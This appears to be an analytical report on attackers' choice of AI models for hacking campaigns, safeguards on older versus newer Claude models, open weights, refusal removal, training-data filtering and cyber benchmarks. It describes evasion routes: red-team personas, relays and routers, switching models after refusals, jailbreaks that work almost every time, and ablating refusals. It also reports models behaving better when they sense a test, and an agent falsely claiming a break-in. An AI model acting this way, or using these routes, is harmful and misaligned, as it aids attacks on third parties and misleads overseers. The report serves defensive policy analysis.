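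The operator then moved Strix from GLM 5.2 to DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the invented run, that change cuts the cost from about $20 to between $4 and $9. The operator was keeping a review of costs per scan, so price is the most natural explanation. The case SOCRadar described in November gives this explanation some support, because the operator in that case ran Strix on DeepSeek models for about $3 a target. Refusals by GLM or poor results could also have prompted the change, but Gambit mentions neither.

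DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 10 September, the first day of the six-day period in which Gambit counted 105 Cairn projects. The operator therefore started using the model within days of its release, and perhaps within hours, too soon to have learned much about what it would refuse or how well it could hack. They were probably relying on their experience of earlier DeepSeek models, the low price and DeepSeek's own claims. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek told customers the new model beat V4 Pro on performance, cost and speed. A customer who believed this had no reason to weigh ability against price when choosing between the two.

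The operator may not have chosen V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek retired the previous Flash model on the same day and temporarily redirected requests for it to the new one. If Cairn was set to use the old model on DeepSeek's servers, it would have switched to V4.1 Flash automatically. DeepSeek announced a similar redirection for V4 Pro from 14 September but later backed away from it, according to Yotta Labs.

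DeepSeek's models evidently complied often enough to be useful, since the projects ran and companies were breached. But this doesn't show that the operator chose them because they complied. Gambit reports refusals only for the models tried in Hermes and doesn't report that the operator tried Claude in Cairn or Strix.

### The finding that Kimi K3 costs too much

The NDTV story includes findings from researchers at TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, on a wider group of attackers, hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state. Charles Li, the firm's chief analyst, says these hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". He says Western models are much sought after, but getting past their safeguards takes more effort. The researchers also mention that DeepSeek is cheap to run and can be customized.

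TeamT5 considers Kimi K3 more powerful than DeepSeek's models, but had recorded no incident involving K3 and believed it was too expensive for hackers to run. CybersecAsia's *Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled cyberattacks using inexpensive open-source AI* (2026) makes the milder claim that K3 is too costly to deploy broadly.

The milder version is easier to reconcile with the Gambit campaign. In the invented run, K3 costs 17 to 34 times as much as V4.1 Flash, which would be a strong reason not to use it for attacks on hundreds of sites. But K3 costs a little over half as much as Opus 4.6, which Gambit's operator paid for and used for steering, so price alone doesn't explain why the operator would avoid K3 for the same work.

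TeamT5 may have meant a different cost, that of hardware. K3 is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about five times as many as V4.1 Flash. A group that wants to keep its prompts off other companies' servers has to run the model on its own hardware, which would be very expensive for a model that large. Gambit's operator didn't have this cost because they bought access through a router.

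The lack of recorded incidents is also weaker evidence than it sounds, since TeamT5 says it can't always identify the model an attacker used. The finding covers only K3, and K3's price doesn't show whether attackers use Moonshot's other Kimi models.

### An operator who set up almost everything

The attacker Unit 42 describes, known as "knaithe", had many models ready but mostly used DeepSeek. Unit 42 found only two sessions in the tool that could call Kimi and the other Chinese models.

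Unit 42 concludes that attackers follow the "path of least resistance", and that safeguards on Western models probably led this attacker to choose the most permissive option. OpenAI provided some direct evidence for this when it told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the attacker. But Unit 42 doesn't say whether this happened before or after the attacker chose DeepSeek, so the refusals may not have caused the choice.

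There is no such evidence for Claude. The recovered Claude Code history has only ten entries, all connection tests or other setup. CybersecAsia says safety measures blocked the operator's malicious requests to both Claude Code and OpenAI's models, but Unit 42 found no malicious requests to Claude.

Compliance also can't explain why the operator preferred DeepSeek to the other Chinese models unless those models refused more often, and Unit 42 reports no refusals from them. Familiarity may have mattered, since the operator already ran a news service about software vulnerabilities that used DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones, and had a DeepSeek-based tool for searching internet-connected machines. DeepSeek was also easy to reach, because the operator connected to it directly but sent Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex through a third-party proxy to make the traffic harder to trace.

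The case also gives reason to doubt the chosen model's ability. In the one session that Unit 42 recovered in detail, DeepSeek's autonomous attacks didn't breach any systems. The operator's confirmed successes, including data theft from three organizations, came from manual work. Unit 42 found signs that the operator had used Codex in the directories where they developed exploits. It calls the correlation with the successful campaigns notable, but the chat logs were missing and it couldn't verify the use. If Codex did help, this operator divided the work much as Gambit's did, with a cheap Chinese model running unattended and an American product assisting the person.

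### Claude Code with a Chinese model inside

Hunt.io's *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes a campaign against government and financial systems in June. The operators used DeepSeek V4 Pro to write the scripts and make the decisions, and Claude Code as the harness that ran the commands and kept the sessions going.

This arrangement lets the operators use Anthropic's software at DeepSeek's prices, without the risk that Claude will refuse their requests. Hunt.io doesn't report why they set it up this way, and the case doesn't show how much compliance and price each mattered, because DeepSeek had the advantage on both. It does show that attackers use this combination, and Reuters' sentence about the NorForge campaign can be read as describing the same one.

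The second campaign that Hunt.io reported, in September, fits the pattern less well. According to *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, the operator had built a harness called SecFlow that could switch between Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek without any change to the task. Three of its five settings were for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek and Qwen each had a direct connection, but the Claude setting went through a private relay that the operator controlled. This suggests that Claude was harder or riskier to reach, though DeepSeek also had relays, so the operator may have been hiding traffic as a general precaution.

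Such an operator can try whichever model is available and switch if it refuses, fails or becomes expensive, so they don't need a lasting reason to prefer one. Talos, Cisco's security research group, saw a simple version of this when an attacker switched from a censored model to an uncensored one, which completed the task.

Other attackers have used Claude for the kind of work that Gambit's operator gave to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic's account, cited by NDTV, Chinese state-backed hackers used Claude Code in September 2025 to attack about 30 organizations autonomously. TeamT5 says that another group, Slime22, used it to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company after posing as a security tester. These attackers may have had more money per target, or cared more about getting into a particular organization. Someone attacking 1,200 shops can tolerate most attempts failing, and so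 has more reason to buy the cheapest model that works.

Mistakes waste money on any model, but less on a cheap one. In the SecFlow campaign, an agent wrongly reported that it had found a way into a system, and the harness kept assigning work based on that claim even though more than 27 follow-up tests failed. Hunt.io doesn't say which model made the mistake. A thousand wasted calls would cost a dollar or two on V4.1 Flash, which an operator might not notice, but about $60 on Opus 4.6, which is more than Fagerland's estimate for an entire successful breach.

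## Safeguards on older models that remain on sale

When Gambit's operator used Claude Opus 4.6 in September 2026, the model was seven months old and Anthropic had released several newer ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* divides a model's life into four stages. An active model has full support and Anthropic's recommendation, a legacy model gets no more updates, a deprecated model still works but has a retirement date, and requests to a retired model fail. Opus 4.6 is still active, so it was fully supported when the operator used it. Anthropic won't retire it before 5 February 2027.

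Anthropic and its cloud partners can still add a filter to Opus 4.6, close an account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control over copies that people have already downloaded.

Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) covered the release of Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, exactly a year before its earliest retirement date. If Anthropic also set the other models' earliest retirement dates a year after release, Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Fable 5 on 9 June, Sonnet 5 on 30 June, Opus 5 on 24 July and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Any of these could be among the newer models that refused the operator's requests. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 came out on 22 and 28 September, too late for the attacks Gambit documented.

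### Why old versions stay on sale

Companies build software around a particular model, and that software can break when a new version behaves differently. When Opus 4.7 came out, for example, users had to re-tune their prompts and harnesses, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. Retirement also interrupts research that compares models over time. Anthropic therefore gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and hopes to make past models available again at some point.

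However, every extra model takes up computing capacity. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available is roughly proportional to the number it serves. It says it retires models to make room for new ones, and its published retirement schedule doesn't depend on how much attackers misuse a model.

Other sellers set their own dates for withdrawing a model. GitHub (2026) announced that it would drop Opus 4.6 from its Copilot programming assistant on 1 September, in the middle of the campaign and five months before Anthropic's earliest date. Google Cloud lists the same earliest date as Anthropic. Dropping a model does little to stop an attacker who can get it from another seller, and Gambit's operator was buying from OpenRouter.

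### What a provider can change without retraining

A model's trained refusals come from the same parameters as its other answers, so a provider can't strengthen them without further training, which in effect produces a new version. Filters, account checks, monitoring and bans are part of the service around the model, so a provider can add them to an old model at any time.

Anthropic's filters are separate from its models. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same parameters, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, which allow Anthropic to sell it to the public. The programming tool Cursor has a setting that lets approved business customers turn off the cyber safeguards on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. According to Cursor's documentation, reproduced in Tech Dev Notes (2026), the blocks come from Anthropic's servers rather than from Cursor.

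A filter that reads only text can work with any model, but a probe has to be fitted to each model separately because it looks for patterns in the model's internal activity, which differ between models. Fitting a probe is still much less work than retraining the model. Anthropic updates these systems between releases. After studying 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, it revised its classifiers, which are models trained to separate harmful traffic from harmless, and extended its probes to cover more warning signs.

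Service safeguards on the same model can vary by seller. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Several companies host Claude, so a customer using a router may face weaker monitoring on one request than on the next. It isn't known whose servers handled the Gambit operator's requests.

Instructions in the harness are another safeguard, but the operator controls them. Anthropic can write warnings into Claude Code, its own harness. Gambit's operator instead ran Opus 4.6 in Hermes, with a system persona that described the agent as a red team operator, someone who attacks systems with the owner's permission.

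### How Opus 4.6 compares with other Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports how often the model refuses malicious requests. In one test, Opus 4.6 refused all but one of 150 malicious coding requests. A harder test put 49 malicious prompts to the model in Claude Code, ten times each. Opus 4.6 refused 83.2 percent of these 490 attempts and complied with about 82. When Anthropic added its usual instructions for Claude Code and a reminder to consider whether each file was malicious, the model complied twice.

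| Model | Refusals, 150 coding requests | Refusals, Claude Code prompts | Same prompts with added instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 83.2% | 99.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 77.8% | 97.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 63.1% | 95.1% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 69.4% | 96.7% |

Opus 4.6 refused more often on the harder test than earlier models did, so it was not unusually compliant for its time. But much of its near-perfect score depended on instructions that an operator using another harness can leave out.

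Opus 4.6 may also be somewhat more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than these results suggest, because models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave better. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with this recognition, the model cooperated with misuse modestly more often. The blogger thezvi discusses this result in *Claude Opus 4.6* and makes the same point about real conditions.

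Anthropic also tested whether the model would help with legitimate security work, such as scanning a network, looking for weaknesses in a website and interpreting a penetration test's results, and counted refusals as failures. Many of the Gambit operator's short prompts, such as those telling the agent to read a vulnerability report and start, look much like these requests. The difference is whether the website's owner has agreed to the test, which a model usually can't check. Opus 4.6 may have helped with a large part of the campaign because Anthropic had trained it to help with legitimate security work. That training can't explain why it helped hide card-stealing code, which no honest tester would need.

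Anthropic was already worried about Opus 4.6's hacking ability when it released the model. Given 30 tries at each challenge, Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. It also solved 66 percent of the tasks in CyberGym, a harder benchmark, on the first try. Anthropic wrote that its existing cyber tests could no longer track progress. It introduced new probes to detect misuse and said it might also block malicious traffic in real time.

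That blocking arrived ten weeks later with Opus 4.7, which Anthropic used to try out new cyber safeguards before releasing more powerful models widely. Anthropic also experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's hacking ability during training. Later models kept the filters, but some regained hacking ability. Without its safeguards, Opus 4.8 is somewhat better than Opus 4.7 at most of the cyber tasks Anthropic tested. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 similar safeguards, although it is less capable than either Opus model. Opus 5 cooperates with misuse less than any other model Anthropic had tested, so its trained behavior seems to have improved too.

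Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes the two categories of request that the filters covered by July. Anthropic blocks activities with almost no legitimate purpose, such as writing ransomware, for everybody. By default, it also blocks high-risk work that defenders do too, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but security professionals can apply for an exemption. For a lot of security work, a user of Opus 4.6 could often get help unless the request looked malicious, whereas a user of a newer model had to show a legitimate purpose in advance.

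It is less clear which filters applied to Opus 4.6 by then. Anthropic's July description covers Opus and Sonnet models without listing versions. But according to Cursor's June documentation, the safeguards apply only to the "latest generations" of Opus, and Anthropic's exemption program covered Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and Sonnet 5, but not Opus 4.6. The simplest explanation is that users of Opus 4.6 didn't need an exemption because the new filters didn't apply to it. Two other sources suggest, however, that it had some filtering. The news site gentic.news advised researchers to apply for an exemption if they needed Opus 4.6 for security work. A reply on Cursor's support forum, in the thread *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, calls the safeguards in 4.7 "stricter" than those in 4.6. Opus 4.6 probably had monitoring and perhaps some blocking, but less than its successors.

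Sela's brief remark that newer models "refused" the operator's requests could therefore mean that the models declined because of their training, or that Anthropic's filters blocked the requests before the models could answer. If filters blocked the requests, Anthropic could have put the same filters on Opus 4.6, but if the models declined because of their training, it could only have approximated that effect from outside the model.

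### Why the threat report has almost no Fable or Mythos cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud, surveillance and data theft. The people responsible used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Except in one case of illicit distillation, none used Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model classes. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on either class, and says that the safeguards on both greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks.

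The finding compares classes of model rather than old models with new ones, so it isn't evidence that newer safeguards work. The Opus class includes both Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, which is newer than Fable 5. Unless Anthropic breaks the cases down by version, they don't show whether attackers preferred models without the filters that arrived with Opus 4.7.

Fable's short time on sale could explain much of its absence from the cases. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) reports that it returned on 1 July after a 19-day suspension, so it was available for about 65 of the 274 days in the period. Suppose Anthropic had found ten cyber cases spread evenly over the period, and a fifth of the attackers would have chosen Fable whenever they could. Anthropic would then expect to find about half a Fable case,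 and would have a 60 percent chance of finding none even if the safeguards did nothing. The case count and the attackers' share are invented, but they illustrate how little an absence of cases means over such a short time. Investigations also take time, so the newest models would have had the fewest completed cases.

The suspension is a reason for caution because it followed the discovery of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Fable's safeguards therefore had at least one known serious weakness, though it was researchers who found it.

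Restricted access probably explains most of the absence of Mythos. Anthropic first offered it to around 50 recipients and later to 150 organizations, according to longform.social, so a criminal couldn't just open an account. Limiting access is also a safeguard, and it may have worked very well, but that doesn't show how well filters would work on a model that anyone can buy.

Price is a weaker explanation. Anthropic's larger plans let subscribers use at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable and Mythos, which suggests that these models are expensive to run, and some attackers may have found Opus good enough. But other attackers in the threat report used stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software, so someone else was charged.

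Anthropic may also have missed some misuse of Fable. Its report covers only the operations it found, and Anthropic chose the most notable of those rather than a typical sample. This probably isn't the main explanation, because Anthropic seems to require most Fable customers to let it retain their data, which should make misuse easier to find on Fable than on older models.

The count may also understate attempts to use Fable. When Fable's filters flag a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, so an attacker who started with Fable might have received every harmful answer from an Opus model. If Anthropic recorded such cases under the model that answered, Fable would rarely appear in the report, however often attackers tried it.

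The Gambit campaign is better evidence that the newer safeguards have some effect. The operator could buy old and new Opus models through the same account at the same price, and the newer ones refused requests that Opus 4.6 carried out, so price and access don't explain the use of the older model. However, this evidence rests on a single remark by Sela and covers only one operator's requests. Anthropic could provide a much stronger test by publishing each version's rate of account bans for cyber misuse, adjusted for customer usage, before and after new filters arrived.

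### Options for older models

The most direct option is to extend the newer filters to every model still on sale. Anthropic wouldn't need to retrain anything, and ideally users who don't do security work would notice no difference.

In practice, some customers would lose a workaround if Anthropic put Opus 4.7's filter on Opus 4.6. The Cursor forum thread began with a customer whose work scheduler for an industrial assembly line was blocked by the filter, and the reply suggested switching to Opus 4.6. Gambit's operator made the same switch, but for the scheduler's author it was a sensible way around the filter's mistake.

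The main reply is that filters are getting more accurate. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that on one benchmark the safety filters triggered 42 percent of the time for Fable 5 but 5 percent for Opus 5, and asks why Anthropic couldn't apply the improvement to Fable. The same question applies to Opus 4.6. Security professionals would still need a way to get exemptions, and in October Anthropic limited its exemption program to recent models, starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic would have to include older models again or tell these users to upgrade.

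Anthropic could instead block high-risk cyber work on older models with no exemptions. Penetration testers who have built tools around Opus 4.6 would have to rebuild them, but they could move to a newer Opus model at the same price. Verified defenders already get reduced safeguards on newer models, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. This seems a fairly small loss for people with a legitimate purpose, as long as Anthropic approves them promptly. The block would also have the same technical weakness as any filter. An instruction to read a report and start is harmless by itself, so the filter has to consider the rest of the session, which makes it more likely to block an ordinary project because of something elsewhere in its code.

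Identity checks would reduce reliance on interpreting each request. For its exemption program, Anthropic can ask individuals for a government photo ID and a live selfie, and organizations for their registration details. It aims to decide on basic access within two days and on penetration testing access within two weeks, though penetration testing decisions have been taking longer. Only organizations can apply for the penetration testing tier. Extending these checks to all users of old models would take up ordinary customers' time, reduce their privacy, and exclude some honest people who lack suitable documents. Anthropic could limit these problems by requiring the checks only for high-risk cyber work.

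Checking the account holder doesn't help if somebody else is using the account. In one case in the threat report, criminals stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. In response, Anthropic requires verified users to replace their keys frequently, and from 15 December it will stop accepting long-lived keys for basic access. Customers of a model router don't need an account with Anthropic, so the router would have to check their identities itself or pass the details on.

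Retiring old models sooner would take those with weaker safeguards off the market, and Anthropic wouldn't have to judge anyone's requests. But every user would have to test and adjust their software, including the great majority who have nothing to do with hacking, and researchers would lose a model they may be studying. Anthropic says retirement also poses risks to safety and to the models' welfare. Supporters of earlier retirement can point out that customers already have to adjust their software eventually, and that GitHub dropped Opus 4.6 after seven months with about a month's notice.

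But retiring a model takes longer than an attack. If Anthropic had announced the retirement of Opus 4.6 on the day Gambit published its report, the usual notice period would have kept the model available until at least 21 November. The operator Gambit described compromised at least 27 companies in six days.

Retiring only Opus 4.6 would also have left older models on sale. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were available in September, and both refused fewer of the malicious prompts in Anthropic's harder test than Opus 4.6 did. An operator who moved back to either would have had a less capable model but would probably have met fewer refusals. Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November and is due to retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027.

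## What Chinese origin and open weights each change about safeguards

Anthropic still controls every copy of Opus 4.6, but DeepSeek has no control over copies of its models that other people have downloaded. This is because DeepSeek released the weights, not because it is a Chinese company. Commentary on AI and hacking often doesn't separate the two. In the opinion article *Dark models*, Lee (2026) argues that hackers like Chinese AI for its low cost and weaker safeguards, and that attacks using it are harder to trace and stop because its makers don't report criminal use. Whether that is right depends on the maker, whether the weights are open, and who runs the server.

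### Maker, weights and host

The maker chooses the training data, trains the model to refuse some requests, and decides whether to tell the public about misuse. Its country determines which government can give it orders. Publishing the weights lets other companies, and users themselves, run the model as hosts. The host receives the text of every request, so it can filter requests, keep records or cut off a customer, wherever the maker is.

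| Model | Maker's country | Weights | Possible hosts | Route in the Gambit campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Public | DeepSeek, other companies, or the user | OpenRouter |
| GLM 5.2 | China | Public | Z.ai, other companies, or the user | OpenRouter |
| Kimi K3 | China | Public | Moonshot, other companies, or a user with a great deal of hardware | No evidence of use |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | Private | Anthropic and its cloud partners | OpenRouter |

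All three Chinese models have public weights and the one American model doesn't, so the breaches alone can't show whether a difference between Claude and the others comes from country of origin or from open weights. American models with open weights or Chinese models with private weights would help separate the two, but neither campaign is known to have used any.

A company hosting an open-weight model can be in a different country from its developer. An American company can run Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on American servers with its own filters, and Z.ai will never see the requests.

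### Whether the operators ran models on their own machines

Gambit's operator seems not to have done so, since Sela mentions only models reached through OpenRouter. Each request therefore went through OpenRouter to whichever company was hosting the model. Either company could have examined the text or refused to process it. OpenRouter could also have closed the account, which was spending about $1,750 a week by late August. The host had less information, since it may have known the customer only as OpenRouter.

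Self-hosting would have required much more than a staging server. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, ran GLM 5.2 on its own cloud servers, which used some of Nvidia's most powerful data-center chips. An operator who could buy a scan for $25 had little reason to rent such machines.

How the NorForge operator accessed DeepSeek is less certain. Hosted access is the likelier explanation, but it is unproven. Antipov named DeepSeek V4.1 Flash because the names of the operator's workflows pointed to that model working with Claude Code. This makes the version more credible and fits an arrangement where Claude Code is the harness and DeepSeek supplies the model. But a workflow's name doesn't show whose servers answered the requests, and the researchers had no bills. Fagerland's $5,000 estimate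 assumes that the operator paid by the token, as customers of hosted models do.

In the separate case that Unit 42 investigated, the attacker known as knaithe also used hosted models. Hermes sent its requests to DeepSeek's own service, so DeepSeek received the text of the autonomous attacks. The tool for calling GLM, Kimi and MiniMax sent its requests to Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes Qwen and hosts its rivals' models.

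None of these attackers is known to have needed to download a model's weights, so someone could have monitored or stopped most of this activity. Open weights still made that harder, because they let many companies host the same model. If DeepSeek had cut off a customer, the customer might have found V4 Pro at another host through the same router. Anthropic can withdraw a Claude model everywhere because its partners sell Claude by agreement with it, whereas withdrawing V4 Pro would require every host to act separately.

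### Which safeguards survive a download

A downloaded model doesn't come with what CAISI calls system-level safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and bans. People who run a model themselves could install a filter, but an attacker won't.

A downloaded model includes its trained refusals, but anyone who has the weights can alter them. CAISI warns that users can remove refusals from open-weight models, so it treats its test results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM 5.2. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) removed refusals from 13 open-weight chat models by American and Chinese developers, with little effect on the models' other abilities.

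An attacker can keep the old version of an open-weight model after its maker publishes a safer one. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) makes this point about DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the three tested for the nonprofit FAR.AI. A known way around the model's safeguards will keep working on existing copies indefinitely.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

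A refusal blocks the use of knowledge a model already has. If the model lacks that knowledge, an attacker can't get it by removing refusals and has to train the model on it, which takes data, computing power and some skill. Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing dangerous text from the data before training begins.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, and compared those trained on ordinary data with those trained on data filtered to remove text that could help somebody make a biological weapon. To save compute, the filter used a keyword check to handle most documents and ran a classifier only on the doubtful ones.

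The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge, as an attacker might, by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, in up to 10,000 steps. The models resisted this substantially, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training. Earlier methods of that kind had mostly failed within a few dozen steps. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tasks.

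But the filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given, for example through a search tool. This is a serious limitation of filtering for agents, because a harness is partly meant to bring in outside information. In the knaithe case, after DeepSeek's first attempt failed, the agent went online, compared recently published vulnerabilities and downloaded attack code other people had written. A filtered model could have read the same pages.

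Hacking knowledge is also harder to filter out than knowledge of biological weapons. Most programmers need to know how a login page can fail, as does anyone defending one, but they don't need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Removing all hacking knowledge would probably make the model worse at programming, which is much of what customers pay for. Removing only finished attack code would do less harm to its programming ability, but that is the material an agent can most easily find online.

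It is unclear how well the results would carry over to much larger models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment, and a larger model may be better at inferring what the filter removed. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't help with the versions of DeepSeek and GLM that people already have.

### How well the models can hack

A model's hacking ability does not show whether it will refuse hacking requests. Official tests of the Chinese models have mostly measured ability, but people sometimes cite the results as evidence about safeguards.

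The best-known result is in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They tested K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each vulnerability, the model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixed it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32.2 percent, GLM 5.2 scored 24.4 percent, and the leading US models, which the assessment doesn't name, averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The US models achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 didn't achieve it on any.

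CAISI had run ExploitBench two weeks earlier for its assessment of GLM 5.2, with older American models. Its results make the gap look smaller.

| Model | ExploitBench, published 8 July | ExploitBench, published 23 July | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | – | 32% (estimated) |
| GLM 5.2 | 21.4% | 24.4% | 39.3% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 32.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | – | 48.4% |
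| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | – | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | – | 65.6% |
| Leading US models, average | – | 76.2% | – |

K3's score of 32.2 percent is well under half of the leading models' average, but only about 6 points below that of Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy. The comparison is rough, because GLM 5.2 scored 3 points higher in the second assessment than in the first. The testers also switched off the system safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. A criminal who bought Opus 4.8 would have got it with the filters on, and might have found K3 more useful for some tasks.

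The UK and US testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, following a 32-step path that they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM 5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole path in one of ten attempts, while the two best publicly released models had done so in six and seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody gives it a way in. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for triggering alarms.

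Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a similar ranking. K3 was much more reliable than GLM 5.2 over long tasks because it kept track of its progress and recovered from failed attempts. GLM 5.2 often completed the early stages but solved none of the challenges in the same suite. On a harder set, K3 made progress but had no verified solutions either.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and found it well short of Opus 4.6. CTF-Archive, the last column of the table, is a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on it from a subset. Across all subjects, including mathematics and science, Opus 4.6 had about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task, so if V4 Pro had an even chance, Opus 4.6 would have about a 75 percent chance. DeepSeek's own tests had put the two models roughly level.

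CAISI rates GLM 5.2 and Opus 4.6 as similar in hacking ability. This makes it less likely that Gambit's operator, who already had GLM, paid for Claude because it was the better hacker. But Opus 4.6 is much better at programming. It scored 60 percent on a CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another language, while GLM 5.2 scored 42 percent. Much of the work the operator gave Claude, such as adjusting code on a shop's checkout page, is closer to programming than to finding vulnerabilities.

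These tests don't measure the kind of attack the shops faced. Attacking Chrome's JavaScript software is specialist work, and the simulated network test starts with the attacker already inside. Cairn's agents looked for mistakes in ordinary websites, and they could fail against most targets and still succeed overall. They also ran on V4.1 Flash, which none of these evaluations covers. Sela nevertheless documents a Cairn project in which agents using a model far less capable than the leading American ones went from a flaw in a website to full control of the server behind it.

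### What the models refuse

The official evidence on DeepSeek's refusals starts with CAISI's 2025 tests of the R1 and V3.1 models. CAISI found that these models trailed American ones most in software engineering and hacking. It separately tested compliance by using a common jailbreak on openly malicious requests. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

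V4 Pro did better on direct requests. In tests in May, it refused every harmful request that Struppek and colleagues made directly, including requests for help with cyberattacks. But their attempts to get around the refusals succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time, with methods that required little skill. One of these methods was already public and had worked on an earlier DeepSeek model.

These tests used DeepSeek's own hosted service, so open weights didn't cause the result. DeepSeek could have put a filter in front of the model, or at least blocked a jailbreak that was circulating on social media. Either it had no filter in May or the filter didn't work. DeepSeek may have added one since, and another host may already have had one.

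GLM 5.2 refused most of the 30 requests for hacking help that CAISI gave it, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorized purpose. It refused most of them even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make its answers less detailed. But when CAISI then gave it ten ExploitBench tasks to measure how far it would get before refusing, it never refused.

The ExploitBench tasks involved building working attacks but did not state a criminal purpose. GLM 5.2 seems to respond to stated intentions more than to the work itself. Gambit's operator gave short technical instructions, which a model that behaves this way would have been unlikely to refuse. Claude has a similar problem because Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 to help with legitimate security testing.

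K3's safeguards also didn't stop it from developing attacks or carrying out offensive operations in the UK–US tests. The assessment came out four days before K3's weights were due to be released, so the testers presumably used a hosted copy. If so, any filters on that service failed too. The assessment gives no refusal rate and doesn't describe how K3 responds to openly malicious requests, so it can't show whether K3 is more or less compliant than GLM 5.2.

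### Whether Chinese models have weaker safeguards

The tests support the claim that these Chinese models are easier to use for hacking than recent American models with their filters on, but not the stronger claim that Chinese models have no safeguards. V4 Pro refused every direct request in one test, and GLM 5.2 resisted public jailbreaks that might have been expected to work. CAISI also tried to hijack GLM with publicly available attacks that hide instructions in emails and documents. GLM resisted all of them and did better than the other open-weight models tested. This resistance protects the user rather than the user's victims, but it suggests that Z.ai takes some security problems seriously.

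CAISI's comparison also favors the American models in one respect. CAISI tested their safeguards with the developers' filters running, as customers would find them, but ran GLM 5.2 on its own servers with no added filters. That setup fairly represents what a self-hosting attacker would face, but it is less informative about Gambit's operator, who bought GLM from a host that may have had filters. CAISI says that tests on hosted versions could give different results, especially for safeguards.

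American models have helped attackers in many cases. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* (2026) covers an earlier Gambit investigation of an intrusion in which one attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 throughout. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of citizens' records over about seven weeks. According to Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude*, the Chinese state-backed group that used Claude Code against about 30 targets in 2025 pretended to be doing legitimate security work and got into a small number of the targets.

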